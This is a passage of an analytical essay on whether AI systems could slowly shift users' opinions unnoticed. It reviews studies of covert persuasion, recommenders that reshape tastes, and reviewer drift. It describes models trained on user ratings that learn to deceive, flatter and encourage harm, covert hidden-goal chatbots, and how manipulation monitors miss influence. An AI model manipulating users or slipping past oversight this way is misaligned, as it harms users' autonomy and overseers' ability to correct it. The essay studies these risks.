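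*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be right, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

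If AI persuades mainly through the quantity of information it provides, a slant faint enough to escape notice loses most of that persuasive power. When instructed to use facts, one of the strongest models made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. An assistant helping someone with a tenancy form can't include 25 claims against rent control without the person noticing.

A faint slant could still have an effect. The figure of 0.3 points per claim is consistent with each extra claim having a small effect, with no minimum dose. But it comes from comparing whole persuasion strategies, which differed in other ways too, so it can't establish what a single added claim would do. The same study found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same subject. This implies the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so influence doesn't require a back-and-forth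 argument.

Open persuasion by AI also compares well with ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions. In the contest with human experts, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

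### How much of each influence lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o that had typically lasted about nine minutes. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. This share, called the retention, largely determines how far repeated influences can add up.

Suppose an AI adds an influence of size d each month, and people keep a share p of whatever has built up from one month to the next. Just after the nth month, the total is

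d(1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹) = d(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

As the months go by, pⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at d/(1 − p).

| Share kept each month | Total after one year | Level it approaches | Months to reach 90% of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7d | 1.7d | 3 |
| 90% | 7.2d | 10d | 22 |
| 99% | 11.4d | 100d | 230 |
| 100% | 12d | no limit | none |

If 40% of a push's effect remains after each month, a lifetime of monthly pushes has less effect than two pushes that never fade. The total rises to the equivalent of ten if 90% remains.

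If Kalla's 0.034 standard deviations were the total after two months of equal pushes, then with 40% retention the total would level off at about 0.04, and the eight weeks would already have produced most of the effect the chatbot would ever have. With 90% retention, the total would approach 0.18, about half the effect of the single open conversation, but would take nearly two years to get close.

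These results assume that the same share of the remaining influence fades every month, which nobody has measured. A follow-up after one month measures only the first month's loss, and the loss may slow down after that. If instead 60% of each month's influence disappeared within a month and the other 40% stayed for good, a survey after one month would find the same 40%, but the total would keep growing by 0.4d a month and reach 5.4d after a year, not 1.7d. With Kalla's figure, the total would be about 0.13 standard deviations after one year and 0.6 after five, well beyond the effect of the open conversation.

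A second follow-up at two months would help to tell these two possibilities apart. Constant retention would leave 16% of the effect of a single conversation, while a permanent residue would leave 40%. This measurement may be the most useful one still missing for judging the third premise.

The monthly influence d may not stay constant either. Someone who has heard an argument ten times is probably influenced less by hearing it again, and an opinion that has already moved has less room to move further. People may also forget a slant they absorbed without noticing sooner than they forget facts from an open debate.

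Other influences can also cancel the AI's. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. A later correction reversed the increase, which suggests that even strong influences can be undone. But the researchers knew which belief to correct and when, whereas nobody would know to correct the beliefs of a user whose assistant had been slightly slanted for a year.

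Another of their findings suggests that d could grow. People whose AI had promoted the conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards, and rated it as more informative, than people whose AI had argued against it. If being misled makes people more trusting, later pushes may work better than earlier ones, but this experiment didn't follow people long enough to test that.

### Influence through writing and feedback

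Some influences seem to work without any open argument. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned one way, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since found similar shifts on other social issues. Most of their participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect.

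These experiments are the closest we have to direct evidence that an AI can change people's opinions without their noticing the influence. They measured the change soon afterwards, so they don't show how much of it lasts. More of it may last than after reading a slanted answer, because a user who accepts a suggestion has put the opinion into her own text. In the Swedish experiments that secretly altered people's survey answers, those who explained an altered answer kept more of the resulting shift in opinion than those who only confirmed it.

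Small biases can also grow as they pass between people and machines. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people to judge whether a set of faces looked happier or sadder overall. The answers were slightly biased towards sad. An algorithm trained on those answers was more biased, and people who then worked with it became more biased over repeated interactions.

In such a loop, the influence d increases each time the system learns from people it has already influenced, so the formula for levelling off no longer applies. A chatbot learns from a far wider mixture of material than this algorithm did, and its developers also correct it in ways that could dampen the loop. The experiment shows that amplification is possible in a simple visual task, which is only weak evidence that it would happen with opinions on a policy such as rent control.

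### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Most persuasion studies concern politics, but people more often ask an assistant for practical help. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the researchers gave the model a hidden goal that was either harmful (such as encouraging risky investments) or in the user's interest. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges.

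Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points, regardless of direction. That is much larger than Kalla's result, but it is weak evidence of how far the hidden goals pushed people. When direction is counted, the typical change was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Random, normally distributed changes with that spread would average about 18 points in size even if the AI steered nobody.

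The study's more useful result is that scores on earlier automated tests for manipulation had little correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues ran the tests on all the conversations. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at just 0.137. Correlations for the others, which covered things like dishonesty or manipulative tactics, ranged from −0.049 to 0.039. Manipulative language often didn't change anyone's mind, and answers that looked harmless sometimes preceded a large change.

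Random variation in people's ratings would weaken any such correlation. The changes in belief were still partly predictable, since four language models that read the conversations forecast them with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But these models also saw each person's first rating, so they could have done fairly well just by expecting extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. The contrast with the manipulation tests may therefore be smaller than it looks.

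Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a much larger study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group read slanted cards about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. A second group talked to an AI with a covert goal and instructions not to deceive them. A third group talked to an AI that also had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

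In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained at least one such cue when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions of the AI did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards on most measures. In the other areas, the extra cues did help with some outcomes, such as getting more people to switch their preferred supplement. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people was associated with more.

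An operator could therefore drop the obvious tricks from a chatbot's answers on policy without losing much influence, and a monitor that searches for those tricks would find far less. This matters for the fifth premise, that no instrument is measuring the total, because a system can detect manipulation without measuring how far its users' views have moved.

Telling users about the manipulation as it happens seems to help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface called DISARM that puts labels below an AI's messages to identify manipulative tactics, explains what hidden goal the tactics may serve, and keeps a summary of the whole conversation. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Those with the interface shifted 78% less towards that goal than those without it.

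That is a far better result than Williams-Ceci and colleagues got from their warnings, perhaps because DISARM points to particular words as people read them. In early interviews, one user of the prototype said they felt that the AI "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". But every participant in the main experiment faced a manipulative AI, so the result doesn't show whether mistaken labels would also put people off honest advice. The interface also searches for recognisable tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, so it would have nothing to label if an assistant merely mentioned one true fact about rent control more often than another.

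### Why persuasion is hard to find outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that the influence of persuasive AI isn't visible anywhere. It ought to be if the best models out-argue champion debaters, since, as Tadepalli points out, every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use this technology. Tadepalli explains this by saying that AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen". Simon likewise thinks that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest, and Kalla's result supports them both.

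The absence of evidence is less informative about small effects. Campaigns are only beginning to use the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes them as experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. An influence of one percentage point would also be unnoticeable among everything else that affects an election. Kalla could detect a difference that small only by comparing users of the covert chatbot with similar people who used an ordinary one.

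Unlike a campaign, an everyday assistant also already has people's attention. However, users mostly want help with things unrelated to rent control. The assistant could raise the subject unprompted, but doing so repeatedly would be easy to notice.

An effect of one percentage point is tiny for an individual but can matter across a population. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum on rent control, divided equally, and all of them use the same slanted assistant. If it converts one in 100 of the 500,000 supporters, 5,000 people switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 10,000. If only a third of voters use the assistant, the change is about 3,300 votes. Some referendums are decided by less than that, though most aren't.

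This illustration assumes that the assistant pushes everyone the same way. Kalla's chatbot instead argued against whatever each user already believed, so across a divided population its effects on supporters and opponents would largely cancel, even if every conversation was persuasive. A thousand assistants with different slants would have little effect on a vote for the same reason. The population effect becomes a serious concern when one widely used system, or several with the same bias, pushes everyone the same way.

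### Longer use and weaker opinions

Kalla's eight-week experiment counts against the third premise in the case it tested, an economic policy on which people already had a view. Gradual influence looks more likely in some other cases.

People may resist an AI less than they would resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position. Many people think of an AI's opinions as fixed, so they see little point in arguing. A slanted assistant may therefore meet little resistance when people hold an opinion loosely.

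Knowledge seems to offer some protection. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much the less informed people changed their views in total. They do fit the idea that an assistant can influence people more when they start with little information. A user who starts with no view also has no earlier opinion to compare with her new one.

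Companion chatbots would be a harder test. Someone who confides in a companion every evening for three years gives it many more chances to influence her than a person who asks an assistant about an economic policy now and then. The companion could also influence her views on things that come up constantly, such as her friends or how much she should rely on the companion. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance among the settings that future studies of manipulation may need to cover. If covert influence fell short in Kalla's experiment mainly because the topic rarely came up, a companion would not face that limit. If it fell short because faint arguments don't move people or their effects soon fade, three years of them might achieve little more than eight weeks did.

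## Why an AI system might push steadily in one direction

The fourth premise requires a cause that keeps an AI system pushing in the same direction for much longer than a single conversation. The cause might be the reward the system received in training, the ratings its users give it, an instruction from its operator, or an aim of the model's own. Even without any of these, a system can lean one way because of patterns it learned from its training data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

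### Rewards for changing the user

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone, and its developers usually reward it for clicks or time spent. It can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, but also by changing her tastes to favor things that are easier to supply.

Suppose a news app shows a user one story about housing in each of two periods. At first she clicks on a balanced story 50% of the time and an angry one 40% of the time. But seeing an angry story makes her like them more, and she then clicks on the next one 70% of the time.

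| Story shown in both periods | Expected clicks, first period | Expected clicks, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Angry | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

A system rewarded only for the next click will show the balanced story both times. A system rewarded for total clicks will give up 0.10 clicks now to gain 0.20 later. It can learn to change her taste without being told to and without any concept of taste, because training tries out different sequences of stories and strengthens the ones that lead to more clicks.

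If the change in her taste were smaller and added only 0.01 clicks in each later period, the system would need more than ten periods to recover the same loss of clicks. Slow change therefore increases the system's total reward only if its horizon, meaning how far ahead its reward counts clicks, is long enough.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a short horizon reliably removes this incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two actions. "Defecting" always earned it half a point more than "cooperating" in the current round but lowered its reward in the next round by a full point. A program that learns only from its current reward should defect, and simple ones almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. With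 large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, because this selection favored higher long-run reward even though no individual program was supposed to pursue it.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, and the same selection process made its users' interests change faster and further. They assumed that seeing a story makes people more interested in similar ones, so the simulation can't show how strong this effect is in real life. But companies also run a kind of selection when they try several versions of a product for a few weeks and keep the one people use most.

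*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) later measured what users lose, using simulated users whose tastes could change. By design, users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender with a long horizon drove nearly all users towards one of those tastes, and one with a short horizon did the same to a lesser degree. The table shows how well the recommendations suited users' tastes at the time, and how well they would have suited the tastes users started with.

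| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender was the best of the three by the usual measure, but its choices were worthless when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but somewhat reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that not all real settings will be like that.

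### Recommenders and real users

Field experiments have since shown that a recommender can move real people's political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is more than three times the shift Kalla found from a covert chatbot over a similar period. The switch did not measurably change which party people identified with.

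Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because some people began following conservative activists while the algorithm was showing them more conservative content, and kept following them after it was switched off. An influence can therefore last by changing what people see later, even if the effect of any one post fades.

The experiment shows a steady push, but it doesn't show that the system gained anything by changing its users. Conservative posts may have attracted more clicks, or the company may have had other reasons to favour them.

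It can also be hard to tell whether a system has created a taste or discovered one that already existed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead, and people kept using the platform more for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that many users already liked celebrity videos but had rarely been offered them, and that their response to the clips led the recommender to show them more. If they are right, users' tastes didn't change, but the record of clicks would have looked much the same if the recommender had created the taste.

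### Ratings from users

Chatbots can learn from their users' approval in a similar way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in users who seemed to want encouragement and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The slanted assistant in the rent-control story leaves out information in much the same way.

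When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any change.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model being trained from lying about failed bookings, but it began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for a trip. Filtering had removed the lies, but the model was still rewarded for avoiding a bad rating, so it learned a subtler way to avoid one.

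All these users were language models, some of which the researchers had set up to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them. A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. In a trial before the release, a small group of users had seemed to like the new version.

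The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that user ratings can push a widely used system in an unwanted direction. The change was large enough for the public to notice almost at once, so the episode is weak evidence that such a push can go unnoticed, though a milder version might have lasted longer.

What people come back for can also differ from what they enjoy. The UK AI Security Institute studied this in a month-long trial with 3,500 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers, led by Hannah Kirk, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At the higher settings it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually "confided" in the user. The Institute's Gausen said in a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, that people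 came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment, and emotional conversations brought no lasting benefit to users' wellbeing or social lives.

Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select for features that seem good at first but harm people later. The trial did not test this, because it did not train any model on people's responses. It does show that a company measuring only how often people return could mistake growing dependence for satisfaction.

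In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) recommends that models learn continuously from each user's engagement, edits and ratings. Gârbacea considers the risk of manipulation manageable if some safety limits apply to everyone.

However, training on approval can push different users in different directions. In the political conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold. An assistant like this would make both supporters and opponents of rent control more confident. It would not turn the supporter in the story into an opponent unless opponents were easier to please.

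### Instructions from an operator

An operator can make an AI system push steadily in one direction with a written instruction. In the covert-influence experiments by Kalla, Shen and Akbulut, researchers gave all the chatbots their goals, and a company could give its own assistant a goal in the same way. The instruction then applies to every conversation until somebody deletes it.

An AI needs little skill to follow such an instruction. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary purchases or personal problems with an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option. In the personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the AI had this instruction and 12.8% when it had no hidden goal. Also giving the AI a set of psychological tactics made almost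 no difference.

At least three quarters of the people with a manipulative AI described it as helpful. In the shopping scenarios, though, 13% of those whose AI had only the hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose AI also used the tactics. The decisions were hypothetical. The AI also argued openly for the bad option and hid only its motive, so the results are better evidence of how easily an operator can direct an AI than of how subtle its influence can be.

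An instruction can also push a model in a direction that isn't obvious from the instruction's wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines a button on X that prompts the AI model Grok to explain a post. The researchers ran X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When the post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed its position and 10% went against it. When the post opposed abortion rights, more than half backed its position and 4% went against it.

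The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the imbalance came from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", and without it no statistically significant bias remained. The guideline doesn't mention abortion. The answers would lean the same way whether X intended the effect or never checked for it.

### Models with aims of their own

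A model could in principle develop an aim that nobody gave it and pursue it over many conversations. Of the possible causes, this one is the most alarming and has the least evidence.

Of these experiments, the one by Williams and colleagues comes closest to showing a planned campaign of manipulation. They let their trained model reason privately before it answered. It usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, often while planning to deceive them, and in rare cases it wrote openly harmful motives. But training had already rewarded the behaviour, and models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach their answers, so the reasoning may have justified the behaviour without causing it. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so they contained no long campaign.

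A long campaign would need the same aim from one conversation to the next. It would not necessarily need memory, because an aim built into the model would bias every copy in the same direction. But the model would need memory to adjust the pace for a particular user, because keeping each step just below what she notices would require information about how she reacted to the last one.

### A lean that nobody chose

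An AI system can push steadily in one direction without aiming to. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to improve or draft social media posts on 13 disputed topics while keeping the writer's meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled human posts on either side. All the models shifted the texts in a consistent direction on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers compared only posts that stayed on the writer's side, since people would probably reject an edit that reversed their opinion.

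Some of this lean may be a general preference for positive wording. On one set of topics, which included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, the model analysed most closely made posts more favourable to everything except atheism. Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal the lean. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they tilted other people's posts, and on atheism the two tended to go in opposite directions.

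These tilts could grow as they spread. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the AI-edited posts they read from others. People who have shifted slightly then write posts that start from their new position, and the AI tilts those as well. If everyone influences others as much as others influence them, the final shift in average opinion is

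(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × B

Here B is the average tilt when the AI edits everyone's original opinion once, λ is the weight people give to their original view, and m is the fraction of an opinion that survives editing. The AI replaces the rest with a position it treats as neutral. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the final shift is about 1.9 times B. The shift stops growing because people hold on to part of their original view and because the AI's edits move them less as they approach its neutral position.

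In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, the shift in opinion reached 8.9 times the tilt from a single edit. That figure comes from a model in which 60% of people have AI edit every post and readers take the edited opinion at face value. Nobody has measured such a shift in a real population. The evidence that AI editing tilts posts is much stronger than the evidence that the tilt changes what readers think.

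### Short horizons

One objection to the fourth premise is that developers mostly reward models for a single answer or a short conversation, and this training can't reinforce a plan that takes a year to work.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows where this objection works. In its example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first push, so the AI loses 100 points, but once converted he gives it 100 points for each further push. The AI breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third, so a system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to start.

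However, in their second example, a short-sighted system uses clickbait and a far-sighted one avoids it, because clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. The model that learned to lie about bookings also looked only one or two steps ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

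Short horizons are therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that present training methods produce long-term schemes. They give less protection against slow changes in users that arise as a by-product. A model that gets a small reward for flattery in every conversation will flatter every time, and this may change the user over a year even though the training optimized only for the next rating.

### Replacement and rivalry

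Companies also replace their models every few months, but a push may continue from one version to the next because successive versions learn from overlapping data, and the company may keep the same instructions and measures of success. Replacing the model would interrupt the push before it added up if each version leaned in a new direction.

Suppose each version has a lean in a random direction, plus a lean 0.3 times as large that all versions share. If the effects never fade, the shared part grows in proportion to the number of versions, while the random parts together typically grow only with its square root. The two are about equal after 11 versions, or nearly three years at four versions a year, and after that the shared part is larger. If the effects fade within weeks, past versions hardly matter, but whichever version people are using still has the shared lean.

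X's feed may be an example of a political lean that persisted. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Their own experiment took place seven years later, after the company had changed owners. Two observations so far apart don't show that the algorithm leaned right throughout.

Competing AI systems could partly offset some of each other's effects on the public as a whole. The editing models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tended to make posts more favourable to abortion rights, while Grok's explanations leaned the other way. On most topics, though, models from different families tilted posts in similar directions, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. Offsetting effects also don't protect someone who uses only one assistant. If several companies train on their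 users' approval, switching between their assistants may only expose that person to the same flattery.

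## How the standards of human reviewers drift

Unlike most users, an overseer looks for changes in an AI assistant. An overseer is a person or body that reviews what an AI system does and can correct it, such as an employee who reads a sample of a chatbot's answers every week. Overseers judge each answer against a standard, but that standard can move too, so they may not notice drift. If they reliably noticed it, the fifth premise, that no instrument is measuring the total, would be false.

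### An experiment with jars of pennies

The experiment most relevant to this question is no longer trustworthy. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four studies in which people played a role like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of how much money it held. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. In the first study, each approval earned them 4% of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more. But the computer had a one in ten chance of checking the estimate, and participants lost $5 if it found they had approved one that was off by more than 10%.

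The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, reached $14 in the eleventh round and stayed there. Both groups therefore saw the same estimates in the last six rounds, all about 40% too high. The table shows how often each group approved those estimates.

| What participants earned money for | Gradual inflation | Sudden inflation |
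|---|---|---|
| Approving estimates, first study | 52% | 24% |
| Approving estimates, second study (two rounds only) | 43% | 12% |
| Approving estimates, third study | 56% | 32% |
| Taking part, whatever they decided, third study | 31% | 16% |
| Judging estimates correctly, fourth study | 19% | 3% |

Greed does not easily explain the difference. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, but the expected penalty was 50 cents, so participants could expect to gain 6 cents at most. In the second study, participants also made their own estimates in the last four rounds. These averaged $11.14 after gradual inflation and $10.23 after the sudden jump. This suggests that the gradual increase raised people's own sense of how much the jar held, though only part of the way to $14.

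Even at face value, the design has a weakness, because people in the sudden group saw ten accurate estimates before the jump and so had more practice at recognising $10 in pennies.

There are also good reasons to doubt the results. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data behind their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman reports never having had the raw data. Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study did not confirm the original results, and no longer stands by the paper's claims. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) had already presented evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Gino lost tenure at Harvard in 2025 (GBH, *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call*, 2025) but continues to claim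 innocence (Bazerman, *Inside an Academic Scandal*, 2025).

These studies give little support to the idea that reviewers accept a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one, because there are no raw data from Bazerman and a replication failed. The idea may still be true, and evidence of fraud in other papers doesn't prove that the data in these studies are false.

A study of people's own misconduct found the opposite pattern. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes an experiment in which 86 students each played the head of a construction company that wanted a public contract. Some could first invite an official to a banquet and later offer a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday immediately. The odds of offering the holiday were 4.82 times higher among those who could offer it immediately. What people do themselves may differ from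 what they tolerate in others, but the result shows that a gradual path does not always make wrongdoing easier.

### When problems become rarer or more common

A reviewer's standard can also move because the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When examples of something become rare, people's idea of what counts as an example widens, which Levari and colleagues named prevalence-induced concept change.

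The effect also appeared in ethical judgements. In another of their experiments, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposed studies. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Someone reviewing an AI system that was getting better might likewise become stricter and miss the improvement.

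Gradual manipulation involves the reverse case, in which problems become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for 22 students, who became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If the same happens with slanted answers, a reviewer will flag a smaller share of them as they become more common. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are slanted in January and the reviewer flags them all. By December, 20% are slanted, but the reviewer flags only the worse half, so the reported rate is still 10%.

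That example is pessimistic. The shift in the experiments mainly affected borderline cases, so reviewers should still recognise blatant ones. Levari and colleagues also tested an increase only with dots. Small steps don't seem necessary either. In an experiment with 37 students, a sudden fall in the number of blue dots widened the concept about as much as a gradual fall did. This kind of drift is therefore another reason an overseer might miss a growing problem, but it gives a manipulator little reason to go slowly.

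### Missing what is rare

In visual searches, people usually become worse at spotting things as those things become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for tools among other objects. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This low-prevalence effect is a concern for airport security and cancer screening. It could also affect AI oversight, because serious failures may be a tiny share of what a reviewer reads.

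The low-prevalence effect seems to contradict the experiments with dots, in which people found more examples as they became rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that much of the difference depends on whether people are told if they were right. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots while the share from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10%. Once blue became rare, people called more dots blue if they got no feedback, but with feedback after every answer they called fewer dots blue and sometimes rejected even the bluest ones.

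Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, so they become more cautious about saying "blue".

People who review an AI's answers probably get lopsided feedback. A user will complain if a reviewer blocks a harmless answer, but may never discover that a reviewer let a slanted one through. Feedback mostly about false alarms would presumably lead reviewers to miss more, but Lyu and colleagues say the effects of partial feedback are unknown. They also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed the low-prevalence effect when they received feedback, but no shift in either direction without it, so the results for dots may not fully apply to skilled work.

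### Reacting to a noisy stream

Overseers also have to decide whether a run of odd answers means the system has changed. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu studied this kind of judgement with coloured balls. Participants saw a series of balls from a source that gave mostly red ones at first and might later switch to mostly blue. They knew how likely a switch was and how the two mixes differed. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

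People paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the system producing them. The illustrative calculation in the table shows why this leads to opposite errors. The first ball is blue in both rows.

| Chance of a switch before the ball | Share of the main colour before and after a switch | Correct probability that a switch has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 3% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% |

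The same blue ball is almost meaningless in the first case and strong evidence in the second. Someone who responds mainly to the ball will give answers that are too similar, and so will be too alarmed in the first case and not alarmed enough in the second. Massey and Wu found that people over-reacted most when the system was stable and the signals were noisy, and under-reacted most when it was unstable and the signals were clear.

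An assistant that rarely changes but whose answers vary a lot from day to day resembles the stable, noisy case, so a reviewer might suspect a change too often. This suggests that overseers don't always react too slowly. False alarms also do harm, because colleagues may stop listening to a reviewer who reports a slant several times and is wrong each time. When a company updates its model often and has clear test results, reviewers may instead put too little weight on a bad result.

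Massey and Wu's participants had advantages that overseers lack. They knew what kind of change to expect and how likely it was, and the change happened all at once. A slow drift has no single moment of change to detect, and the overseer may not know what the new state would look like.

### The Challenger launch decision

Professional reviewers can also notice every problem and still accept a growing risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

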